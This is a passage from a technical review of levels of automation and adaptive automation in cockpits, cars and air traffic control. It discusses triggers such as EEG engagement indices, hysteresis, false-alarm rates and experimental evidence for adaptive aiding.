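| 3 | Feature | Feature | Driver, when asked | Limited conditions |
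| 4 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Wherever a person could drive |

The level applies to a feature, not to the whole car. The same car might have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature that parks it in certain garages, and it is at level 0 whenever the driver has both switched off. The shorthand "a level 4 car" can therefore mislead a buyer.

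The levels cover only sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control act only for a moment, so a car with both is at level 0, the same as a car with neither. On the ten-level scale, emergency braking alone might be around level 7, because the car brakes without asking and the driver finds out at once. The standard also leaves out choosing the destination and the route. These exclusions are sensible for classifying who is driving, since a driver whose car can brake in an emergency still has to do all the driving, but they make the levels a poor guide to how safe a car is.

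Counting combinations helps explain why a single ladder is workable for driving. Either the driver or the feature can perform each of four functions: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and taking over. That again gives 16 combinations, but the six levels use only six, in which the feature performs none of the functions, steering alone, speed alone, both, both plus watching, or all four. (Level 1 covers two combinations, while levels 4 and 5 share one and differ only in where the feature works.) Many of the other ten would make strange products, such as a feature that can recover from a failure on its own but relies on the driver to notice a pedestrian. The driving functions depend on each other in a fairly natural order, but the systems on a flight deck mostly don't, and pilots have good reasons to use combinations that a ladder would leave out.

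### When functions affect each other

A separate level for each function works best if the functions are independent, but even those of the autopilot and the autothrottle are linked. An aircraft can control its speed by changing thrust, or by keeping thrust fixed and raising or lowering the nose, so which system controls the speed depends on the modes of both. Suppose the autopilot has been holding the speed with the nose while the engines idle. If the pilot disconnects it and levels off, the aircraft will slow down unless someone adds thrust. The pilot has also taken over control of the speed, perhaps without noticing.

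In 2009 a Boeing 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam. A faulty altimeter had caused the autothrottle to reduce thrust to idle, as it normally would just before touchdown. The autopilot kept following the descent path by raising the nose, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled. A list of each function's automation level would have been the same as on a normal approach with both systems on. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites the accident in discussing how pilots can miss something as basic as a low airspeed.

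Errors also pass from guidance to control. If a pilot enters the wrong route in the flight management system, the autopilot will follow it accurately. The FAA's circular cites a sample of reports in which pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using the system. In this case, the reliability of guidance limits the level of automation that makes sense for control, and a designer who rates the two functions separately could easily overlook this.

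Workload also adds up across functions, so levels that are reasonable for each function can still produce an unreasonable total workload. A new system may seem to reduce workload when a designer looks at it alone, but every additional system also needs operating and monitoring. The working group heard of one whose spoken callouts drowned out air traffic instructions at critical times. Pilots invented replies to automatic callouts that needed none, because they felt uncomfortable doing nothing. The FAA's framework treats the combined complexity of all the automated tasks as a possible risk in itself.

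### Who writes the list

Setting a level for each function also requires a list of functions, and different people can draw up different lists for the same aircraft. For example, when the autopilot is on and the autothrottle is off, the automated share of the flying is half if the list consists of steering and speed, but two-thirds if it splits steering into sideways and vertical control.

NASA's list has the same weakness. It contains 137 functions, 55 of them in the prelaunch phase. Seven of those 55 concern different sets of flight rules, and all seven received identical scores. Merging them into one function would raise the phase's average level, because the seven score lower than most other prelaunch functions.

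Experts also don't always agree on what a function includes. ACT ARC found that people understood terms like guidance and control in general but disagreed about the details, such as whether "autoflight" was guidance, control or both. Its definitions put the autothrottle under control and the flight management system under guidance, but the FAA notes that a flight management system may also manage thrust. An airline and a manufacturer could therefore assign the same thrust calculation to different functions.

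The right list of functions depends on its purpose. An engineer might want an entry for each piece of software, while a pilot needs one for each task they might suddenly have to take over. A comparison between two aircraft is meaningful only if it uses the same list for both, preferably one written before anyone knew how either would score.

### Mode confusion

Even an agreed list with accurate levels leaves out the modes. An autopilot might be climbing at a fixed speed, climbing at a fixed rate or following a stored path. The level is the same in each case, but the aircraft will behave differently if it picks up ice and climbs less well. The working group found that pilots still made errors because they were confused about the mode, and that highly integrated flight decks and features added to older aircraft meant pilots needed to know more.

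Changing a mode for one task can also change the level of automation in another that seems unrelated. Flight instructors described a simulator exercise in which an engine fails. The procedure requires the crew to switch the collision avoidance system to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions to climb or descend. This lowers the level of automation for avoiding collisions, and the system stays in that mode afterwards. When the instructors later introduced a conflict with another aircraft, crews commonly took no avoiding action, even when they could have seen the other aircraft. The instructors thought that training had taught pilots to wait for a command.

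One defence is for pilots to say each mode change aloud. According to the FAA's circular, this works well until workload rises, when pilots sometimes stop doing it. Some airlines therefore require callouts only for unexpected changes and for expected ones during critical phases, such as when the crew abandons a landing.

Designers can also reduce the number of modes, as both the working group and the FAA's framework recommend. The framework also recommends giving pilots fewer settings and combinations to manage. This conflicts to some extent with letting pilots choose freely among combinations, because they have to learn and remember how each one behaves.

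The FAA's circular suggests a compromise in which an airline lists, for each phase of flight, the combinations it allows and the mode changes pilots should expect. Pilots might then have to learn six combinations instead of 16, and the airline could include useful ones that a ladder leaves out.

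## Signals that change the level during operation

When an airline lists the allowed combinations for each phase of flight, the pilots still have to switch between them. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level itself in response to an event or measurement, called a trigger.

The idea of changing the level of automation during operation dates from 1974 and a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. According to Inagaki, the researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. One of the researchers, William Rouse, concluded that a task need not be assigned permanently to either. In 1977 he proposed moving tasks between operator and machine from moment to moment to keep the operator's workload near an optimal level. Hancock and colleagues also proposed adapting to workload in 1985.

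Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, compared ways of triggering changes in the level of automation in tactical aircraft. They warned that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit.

Some changes in the level of automation during operation are not adaptive. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force them to switch to a runway without the equipment for one. They have to disconnect the autopilot and fly a stressful approach by hand. They make this change because the new runway requires it, not because anyone judged that it would help them or the flight.

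### The adaptive loop

An adaptive version of the air traffic conflict tool would repeat six steps.

1. Measure something, such as the number of aircraft or the controller's heart rate.
2. Infer from the measurement whether the controller needs more help or less.
3. Choose what to change.
4. Make the change.
5. Tell the controller.
6. Measure again to see whether the need remains.

At the third step, the tool could move from level 4 to level 6 for decisions. It could also start automating another stage, for example by predicting conflicts that the controller had been working out alone. Or it could take over a separate function, such as handoffs.

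In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski change how many objects the machine handles. A crew has to identify every aircraft and vessel that its ship's sensors detect. When the crew is overloaded, the machine identifies more of them, which the paper calls global aiding. In local aiding, the machine steps in on a single case that the crew has missed, such as a missile that nobody has engaged by a certain distance. The crew may not be overloaded in that case, so a measure of workload would not reveal the need.

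Designers can easily neglect to tell the operator that the level has changed. Inagaki gives the example of cruise control that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. If a third car cuts in between them and the driver wrongly believes that the system is now following it, the driver may not brake. Similarly, a controller who thinks the conflict tool is still at level 6 when it has dropped back to level 4 might wait for an instruction that the tool will never send.

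Researchers commonly divide triggers into five kinds. The rules in the table are invented examples for the conflict tool.

| Trigger | Input | Example of a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical event | State of the traffic or equipment | Raise the level if two aircraft will be too close within two minutes |
| Operator performance | Speed and accuracy of the controller's work | Raise it if the controller answers calls much more slowly than usual |
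| Physiological signal | Activity of the heart, eyes or brain | Raise it if brain activity indicates overload |
| Model | Predicted demands or behaviour | Raise it if the expected traffic exceeds what the model says a controller can handle |
| Hybrid | Two or more of these | Raise it if traffic is heavy and brain activity also indicates overload |

### Critical events

Event triggers are the simplest signals because they need no information about the operator. Barnes and Grossman described three versions in 1985. In emergency logic, the automation acts without the pilot, for example when it detects a missile within a critical distance. In executive logic, it prepares an action but leaves the final decision to the pilot. In automated display logic, it takes over the less important displays so that the pilot can concentrate on the rest. Inagaki puts executive logic at level 5 on the ten-level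 scale and the other two at level 7 or above.

The naval defence system Aegis uses a small set of rules that the ship's commander chooses for the current situation. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but the operator still has to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, it defends the ship without waiting for human action. According to the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, the rules are kept few and simple so that the person planning a mission can understand their consequences. They may still interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

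The main weakness of event triggers is that they don't account for differences in how an event affects each operator. An experienced controller might cope easily with a situation that overwhelms a tired one, who might also need help when no critical event has occurred. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014) still recommends event triggers for nuclear control rooms when time is critical, along with other kinds of trigger.

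### An engine failure just before take-off speed

Inagaki's analysis of engine failure during take-off shows how the time left can determine who should decide. The right response depends on V1, a speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot should stop. Otherwise, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

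The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki built a probabilistic model that allows for false alerts, misunderstandings, hesitation, and the losses from wrong or late decisions. He then compared the expected losses after an alert when the pilot has authority with those when the computer does.

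In this model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why authority might shift between the pilot and the computer. Suppose 10% of alerts are false. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert below V1. The pilot recognises every false alert but, when the engine has really failed, sometimes hesitates until it is too late to stop safely. Each such hesitation counts as a loss of 100 units.

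| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the pilot hesitates too long | 1% | 30% |
| Cost of a needless stop | 20 | 50 |
| Average loss if the pilot decides | 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.30 × 100 = 27 |
| Average loss if the computer decides | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |

At the lower speed, the pilot's ability to recognise a false alert matters more than how fast the computer reacts. Just below V1, the computer's reaction time matters more, even though a needless stop is riskier there.

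Inagaki also proved that the cockpit display has to change if pilots are to keep authority at all times. An "engine failure" message means abort the takeoff if the aircraft is below V1 and continue if it is above, so pilots have to interpret the message when they have almost no time. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that said "Go" or "Abort" and found it more effective than a conventional one. But decisions were still less accurate with this display alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

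These proofs hold under the model's assumptions. To set the speed at which authority changes, a designer would need realistic figures for how often pilots hesitate and how often alerts are false. The crew would also need to know the arrangement beforehand, because an accelerating aircraft passes from one speed range to the next within seconds.

### Operator performance

A performance trigger changes the level of automation when the operator's work becomes slower or less accurate. It adapts to the individual and needs no sensors on the body, but it may act only after the operator has needed help for some time. People can also keep up their performance on the main task by working harder and neglecting less important tasks.

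Designers can use neglect of a secondary task as an early warning. Kaber and Riley gave people a main control task and a secondary monitoring task, and changed the automation of the main task when performance on the secondary one declined. De Greef and Arciszewski consider it unfeasible to add an artificial task to real work just to measure performance. Le Blanc and Oxstrand point out that operators in a highly automated control room may have so few visible tasks that there is little performance to measure.

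### Physiological signals and the engagement index

Physiological signals can be measured even when the operator is only watching. Researchers have used heart rate, pupil size and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) compared several EEG indices of how engaged a person is in a task. They judged this one the best:

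engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

The index is beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power, where power is the strength of brain activity within a range of frequencies. *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) used 4 to 8 cycles per second for theta, 8 to 13 for alpha and 13 to 22 for beta. Earlier research had linked beta activity to arousal and theta activity to poor attention. If beta power is 6, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 6/12, or 0.5. If beta rises to 9 and alpha falls to 6, the index becomes 9/10, or 0.9.

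The experimenters used the engagement index to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Under negative feedback, the system counteracts changes in the index. When engagement falls, the person has to take over the tracking, which should raise it again. When engagement rises, the computer takes over. Positive feedback reverses the rule, so a person whose engagement is falling has less to do.

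Pope and colleagues expected negative feedback to cause frequent switching that kept the index within a narrow range, and positive feedback to cause longer, more irregular periods in each mode. They judged each index by how clearly it produced this pattern. Their experiment had only six participants, so Freeman repeated it with 36, assigning 12 to each of three indices. The index above again produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive, while the other two showed no consistent pattern.

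This is good evidence that the index responds to the change between manual and automatic control, which the loop requires. It is weaker evidence that the index measures engagement, because a signal that only reflected hand movement on the joystick could produce the same switching.

Freeman also identifies a possible problem with the rule, which used the slope of the index rather than its level. Suppose a person's index is usually 0.6 but has dropped to 0.3 and is now rising slowly past 0.35. Because the index is rising, the rule would switch the task to the computer even though the person is still much less engaged than usual.

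Another difficulty is that low engagement can have opposite causes. In *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, Stephens, Dehais and colleagues (2018) explain that people disengage when a task demands too little or more than they can manage. Giving the task back to a bored operator may help, but giving it back to someone who has stopped trying because of overload would add to the overload. The system would need to combine the index with a measure of how demanding the task is.

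Byrne and Parasuraman (1996), in *Psychophysiology and Adaptive Automation*, distinguish two roles for psychophysiological signals. During research and design, the signals can show how different forms of automation affect people, which helps designers write better rules for adapting the automation. During operation, they can help regulate the automation, along with performance measurements and models of the operator. Byrne and Parasuraman thought the signals might be especially useful for preventing poor performance when automation leaves people with too little to do.

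They also called for research on individual differences and learned responses. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman later trained people to estimate their own engagement, and the trainees picked the correct range out of six about 70% of the time. According to Stephens and colleagues, the trainees could then keep their engagement steadier, so the system switched less often. Because operators can learn this control, rules calibrated on a new operator may not suit the same person after months of practice. Stephens and colleagues therefore propose a second, slower loop that adjusts the rules to long-term trends.

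Even an accurate physiological signal can mislead the system. The body takes time to react, so the measurement lags behind the workload. An operator who is working hard may also be coping well. A general sign of strain does not identify which kind of help to give. The 1992 report gives the example of a pilot who is overloaded with visual information but can still deal with spoken messages.

### Models and hybrids

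Model-based triggers estimate the operator's needs from a theory of the task or of human behaviour. One kind compares the operator's actions with known procedures and plans to infer what the operator intends. Another treats tasks as a queue that the operator handles one at a time, and calculates when the queue will become too long. A third predicts which tasks will interfere with each other because they draw on the same mental resources, such as two tasks that both involve listening.

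A model of the operator can predict overload before it happens, and designers can build and test it in advance. But it represents a typical operator and may be wrong about the person at the controls. The best level also depends on what the designer wants to improve. When Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 was best for workload.

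Hybrids combine several kinds of trigger to compensate for the weaknesses of each. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) specify one in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. Their digital assistant, CODA, may take over only non-critical tasks, such as reminders to pass on routine information, and the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In Manual mode, CODA monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light mode, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong mode, it takes the task unless the controller objects.

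CODA uses separate indices for traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Each is low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and in the near future. The score for each index is

S = w₁ × current value + w₂ × predicted value,

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores determines whether the mode should change. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5, so the assistant can offer help before the peak arrives.

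The mental-state estimate comes with a confidence rating, and CODA can't enter its strongest mode when the estimate is missing or unreliable. The rules for the middle mode, Proactive-Light, are less clear. High traffic alone can move CODA up to this mode, but another rule returns it to Manual whenever the estimate is unavailable. Taken literally, these rules could switch CODA back and forth between the two modes during a busy period. Veyrié and colleagues let a separate safety setting determine whether CODA may use Proactive-Light without the estimate, a choice any real system would have to make.

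Three indices, each with one of three values now and one of three in the near future, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The designers also group these combinations with a decision tree to make the rules easier to check and explain. The tree gives a recommendation after at most four questions.

### Preventing rapid switching

Taylor (2013) warns in *What to Automate* that changing the level can itself briefly lower the operator's performance, so a system should not change it more often than necessary. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

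Suppose the conflict tool raises its level of automation whenever a workload score is above 70 and lowers it otherwise. If the readings are 69, 71, 69, 72 and 68, the level changes four times although the workload has hardly changed. Designers can add several safeguards to this threshold.

An averaging window smooths out brief fluctuations. Freeman's system averaged the signal over a 40-second window and updated the average every two seconds. Such an average lags behind sudden changes. After a jump in the signal, it takes 20 seconds to move halfway to the new value.

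Hysteresis means using one threshold for raising the level and a lower one for reducing it. If the tool raises its level when a reading is above 70 but reduces it only when a reading is below 60, the five readings given earlier cause one change instead of four.

The gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering the level of automation also has to allow for how much the automation reduces workload. Suppose heavy air traffic gives a controller a workload score of 75, and the higher level of automation brings it down to 58. If the lower threshold is above 58, the tool would withdraw its help, the score would return to 75, and the cycle would start again. Setting the lower threshold at 50 would prevent this. The tool could also use the amount of traffic as its trigger, because helping the controller doesn't reduce the number of aircraft.

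A minimum dwell time makes the system stay at each level for a minimum period, such as two minutes, before changing again. In CODA, the wait comes before the change, and the score has to stay beyond the threshold for a set period. That period is at least as long for moving down as for moving up.

All of these safeguards delay help. A 40-second window followed by a 30-second wait could miss an overload that lasts only a minute. Triggers with a known deadline, such as an approaching missile, therefore need to bypass them.

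### Why most triggers can be wrong

If overload is rare, even a good detector will often trigger when there is none. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and the detector triggers in 90% of those minutes (90% sensitivity) and stays off in 90% of the others (90% specificity). About two-thirds of its triggers will be false alarms.

| | Minutes out of 1,000 | Triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
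| Overloaded | 50 | 45 |
| Not overloaded | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Only 45 of the 140 triggers are correct, or about 32%. In general, if *b* is the share of minutes with overload, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of correct triggers is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)).

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 34%, whereas 99% specificity would raise it to about 83%. According to *Humans and Automation*, designers often cause false alarms by ignoring how common a condition is when they set the threshold for detecting it, and people then neglect or underuse the automation.

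Requiring the detector to respond in two consecutive minutes would greatly reduce false triggers if its errors were independent. For two-minute periods when the controller is overloaded in both minutes or in neither, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), but false triggers would fall from 10% to 1%. If the controller were overloaded in 5% of these periods, about 81% of triggers would be correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because whatever caused an error in the first minute, such as a loose electrode, may well persist into the second.

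How much a false trigger matters depends on what it does. An unnecessary offer of help briefly distracts the operator, whereas a needless takeover removes a task they were coping with and may leave them less aware of what is going on.

### How well sensors detect workload

*A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload Adaptive Systems* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload. These programs learn from examples that someone has already labelled, say as low or high workload, so their accuracy measures only how well their estimates match those labels.

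In 41 of the studies (54.7%), the labels came from objective measures, usually the difficulty of the task or how well people performed it. Another 21 (28%) used people's own ratings, typically given after a task. The rest used fixed rules, automatic grouping or a mixture. Researchers have not agreed on a standard method.

Both common ways of labeling the sensor data have drawbacks. A rating at the end of a task can't show which minutes were hard. A program trained on task difficulty may learn only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which an air traffic system could do more simply by counting aircraft. Sensors would be most useful for detecting that one controller is struggling with traffic that another finds easy, but both controllers get the same label when labels are based on task difficulty.

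Average accuracy was 85.6% in the 44 studies that tested programs on the same people who had supplied the training data, and 80.3% in the 13 that tested them on new people. Because the studies used different tasks, the gap of about five points does not show how much accuracy a particular program would lose with a new operator. Low accuracy was also more common with new people, as 54% of those studies reported accuracy below 80%, compared with 27% of the others.

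Moving to a new task can be harder still. In one study, a program was 95.29% accurate at a single level of difficulty, 72.2% across levels and 53.83% across tasks. The best result on new people, 98.66%, came from ten men doing a simple memory task.

Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. If overload occurs in 5% of minutes, a program that never detects it is 95% accurate but useless. At that rate, if a detector had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, close to the average accuracy for new people, only about 17% of its triggers would be correct.

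In 64 of the 75 studies, researchers analysed recordings afterwards, and in the other 11 they monitored workload in real time. In only seven studies (9.3%) did they test a system that responded to people's workload while they were working. Wen and colleagues, for example, measured blood oxygen in the brains of eight licensed pilots in a virtual cockpit and used a language model to choose visual, spoken or written cues for them. Luo and colleagues used drivers' eye movements, among other signals, to adjust how strongly a simulated car helped with the steering. Other systems changed the difficulty of a secondary task, so not all seven studies tested changes in the level of automation.

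CODA's design reflects this evidence by making the mental-state estimate optional. Traffic and task load can trigger offers of help without it. Veyrié and colleagues specify the design but do not measure its effect on performance.

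## Effects of changing the level, and who should change it

An adaptive system determines both how much automation an operator gets and when. Suppose the conflict tool moves from level 4 to level 6 for 15 minutes of each hour, always when traffic peaks, and controllers make fewer errors than when it stays at level 4. The timing may have mattered, or 15 minutes per hour at level 6 may have helped regardless of when they came. If the second explanation is right, the tool doesn't need triggers to time the change.

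A yoked control group can separate these explanations. Experimenters pair each member of this group with someone in the adaptive group and give both the same sequence of switches. The switches follow the needs of the person in the adaptive group, but they reach the person in the control group at more or less arbitrary moments. Both get the same amount of automation, so if the adaptive group does better, the timing probably mattered. Several of the best-known experiments on adaptive automation had no such group.

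### A ten-minute return to manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work makes people better at noticing automation failures. Over three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while monitoring an automated engine status task. In one adaptive group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the other, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set criterion did so. The control groups left the engine task automated throughout.

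All groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more.

The control groups had more automation and no manual practice, so this experiment shows that an interruption helps, not that its timing matters. A group that took over for ten minutes at some unrelated point would have tested the timing. The first adaptive group offers a hint, because its switch came at a fixed time regardless of how anyone was doing, and monitoring still improved. A simple schedule may therefore be enough to counter complacency, with no sensors at all. (Most people were monitoring badly by then, so a fixed time probably suited nearly everyone.)

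The manual period might have helped by reminding people what normal readings look like, or just by breaking the monotony. If monotony was the problem, a rest or a different task might work equally well.

### Switching on a schedule

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation and how long it stayed on. The computer took over and returned control at preset times, while participants also monitored a gauge as a second task. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports that performance on the main task depended mostly on the level, whereas intervals of automation improved monitoring of the gauge. In Kaber's 1997 experiment, which seems to be the source of the data, participants also rated their workload lower when the periods of automation were longer.

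This experiment compared different amounts of help. The help wasn't timed to when people needed it, so the experiment couldn't show whether well-timed help is better than the same help at unrelated times. De Greef and Arciszewski nevertheless include it, along with the experiment on manual control, in a list of seven studies showing that adaptive automation has benefits such as better performance, lower workload and greater situation awareness. Both experiments found benefits, but neither is evidence that a system needs to detect when its operator is struggling.

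### Experiments that isolate timing

The clearest test comes from Prinzel (1998), *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*. Thirty-six participants did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In the adaptive group, the switches followed each person's brain activity, as in the engagement experiments of Pope and colleagues. A yoked group got the same sequences of switches, and a third group got random sequences modelled on them.

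The adaptive group made smaller tracking errors than the other two groups and rated its workload lower. Its members also showed larger brain responses to tones they had to listen for while tracking, which researchers often take as a sign of spare attention. The yoked group had the same switches in the same order, so the amount of automation can't explain the difference.

Prinzel found the predicted benefit under negative feedback, where a person has to take over the tracking when their engagement falls. This rule is rather specific, and tracking is a simple task that involves no decisions. The experiment is good evidence that timing can matter, but it doesn't show how much timing would matter to a controller deciding which aircraft should turn.

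Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, used a more complex task in which operators supervised simulated aircraft. A neural network estimated the operators' workload from physiological signals and turned on an aid when workload was high. Performance improved more than when the aid came on at random. This comparison controls for the amount of automation if both conditions provide similar amounts of aid. The improvement was also greater when the experimenters set the threshold for each operator instead of using a group average, which suggests that part of the benefit came from fitting the system to the person.

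### Adapting one stage at a time

Most early research on adaptive automation applied it to monitoring or manual control. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) examined whether adaptation works equally well for all four stages of information processing. They tested 40 students in five groups of eight. Four groups each had adaptive help with a different stage, and the fifth worked manually.

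The students had to find aircraft on a radar screen and clear them to land before they collided or reached the centre. Most of the screen was dark, and the students moved a small window around it to see what was there. To clear an aircraft, they clicked once to establish communication and again several seconds later to issue the clearance.

| Stage | What the computer did when the help was on | Aircraft on the radar at once |
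| --- | --- | --- |
| Information acquisition | Moved the window and could lock it on to an aircraft | 5 |
| Information analysis | Listed each aircraft's speed, direction, distance and risk of collision, in random order | 6 |
| Decision selection | Listed the aircraft in order of priority | 6 |
| Action implementation | Issued the clearance automatically after the first click | 5 |

Whether the help was on depended on the student's performance on a second task, watching a gauge. The help came on if performance fell more than one standard deviation below the student's average in training, and turned off when it rose more than one standard deviation above that average. An experimenter listened for a beep through an earpiece and made each switch by pressing a key, and the students got no warning.

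When the automation was on, students whose action stage was automated cleared the largest share of aircraft, although the differences between stages did not reach the usual threshold for significance. In the second trial, this group also did better during its manual minutes than the group that always worked manually. During automated minutes, students did better at gauge monitoring when the computer helped with acquisition or action than when it helped with analysis. Overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the adaptive groups and the manual one.

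Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to changes in the automation of sensing and acting than to changes in the automation of analysis and decisions. This may be right, but the groups also faced different amounts of traffic. The experimenters used ratings from four pilot participants to choose five or six aircraft for each group, so that the workload would be roughly equal. The sensing and acting groups had five. Because the score was the percentage of aircraft cleared, a student who cleared the same number would score about a fifth higher with five aircraft than with six.

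The result for information analysis shows how an adaptive loop can fail. The table of aircraft took so much attention that students monitored the gauge worse with it than without it, but the trigger was based on the assumption that help would free up attention. Once poor gauge monitoring had switched the table on, the table made it harder for the student to reach the score that would switch it off. Kaber and colleagues describe the strategy as ineffective for managing workload in this condition.

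The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the manual group received no automation and no group received the same amount as the adaptive groups at unrelated moments. Students in the adaptive groups had help for 26% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Another experiment also suggests that help should match the demand. Sixty students remotely drove a simulated ground vehicle while watching for threats and for changes on a map, which became harder to watch at regular intervals. Some heard a sound whenever the map changed, and others got automatic driving. Providing the help only when the map was demanding reduced workload for those with the sound but increased it for those with automatic driving. Driving was not the demanding task, so switching its automation on and off probably added work without relieving much.

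### Trials with working operators

Kaber and colleagues summarise a 1997 experiment in which Hilburn and colleagues had experienced air traffic controllers handle arriving traffic with a tool that calculated flight paths, detected conflicts and suggested solutions. The tool was always off in one condition, always on in another, and on only during heavy traffic in a third, adaptive condition. Mental workload rose least in the adaptive condition.

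Here the adaptive condition had less automation than the condition with the tool always on, so extra help can't explain its advantage. The advantage might come from having less automation to monitor. Turning the tool on only in light traffic would have helped to test this explanation.

Few recent trials have involved working operators. In 2025, Bonelli and colleagues reported a first evaluation of CODA, the digital assistant for controllers, with people using it. Veyrié and colleagues describe those results as preliminary, and in their own paper they say only that they expect a benefit for controllers, not that they have shown controllers can handle more traffic. Wen's trial with eight licensed pilots adjusted visual and spoken cues to their workload, so it tested how information is presented more than the level of automation. Designers cannot yet estimate from either trial how much adaptation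 helps at work.

### What a meta-analysis of 35 studies adds

Johnson searched for experiments published between January 2000 and August 2025. Of 280 records, about 50 seemed relevant enough to read in full, and 35 were included in the analysis. To be included, an experiment had to compare automation that changed during operation with fixed automation or manual work.

The analysis expresses each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average person in the better condition does better than about 69% of people in the other.

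| Outcome | Average *g* in favour of changing automation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Johnson calls the effect of 0.5 on workload large, though it is medium by the usual convention. "Safety" mostly means situation awareness and responses to simulated failures, because accidents are rare in laboratory studies.

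The main problem is that the averages combine studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work. The comparison with manual work largely tests whether automation helps at all. Someone deciding whether to replace a fixed system with an adaptive one needs the comparison with fixed automation by itself, which the analysis doesn't report. It also doesn't report a separate estimate for studies that matched the amount of automation.

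The results are also hard to check. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies or give figures for how much the results varied between them, despite promising those figures in the method section. Johnson also cites studies by Park and Wang as evidence on workload but leaves them out of the reference list, and lists Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper under the title of their 1999 one. All three stated confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be surprising if a different number of studies measured each outcome, although rounding may explain part of it.

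Johnson concludes that adaptive automation works best when events or the operator's state trigger the changes, the reason for each change is visible, and the operator can quickly override it. Johnson reports that state triggers gave the largest gains and performance triggers the smallest and least consistent, but gives no effect sizes for this ranking. Johnson also calls for open data to make such comparisons between groups of studies possible, which suggests that the evidence for them is thin. The three conditions are sensible advice, but they don't have the same statistical support as the averages.

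Even less evidence supports the closing claim that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills. Only two of the 35 studies tested what skills people had retained by having them work manually afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

### Leaving the switch to the operator

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes it from static automation, in which the division of work is fixed. The boundary is not very clear. The review counts an ordinary autopilot as static because it always does the same job once it is on, but a pilot who turns it on and off to suit the situation is also changing the level during operation.

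The simplest adaptable system is a switch or a menu of levels. This works for one or two functions, but an operator supervising several vehicles may not have time to set a level for each task on each vehicle. To solve this problem, Miller and Parasuraman proposed delegation interfaces in the same 2007 paper that redefined levels as patterns of roles across tasks. Their prototype, Playbook, planned missions for uninhabited aircraft.

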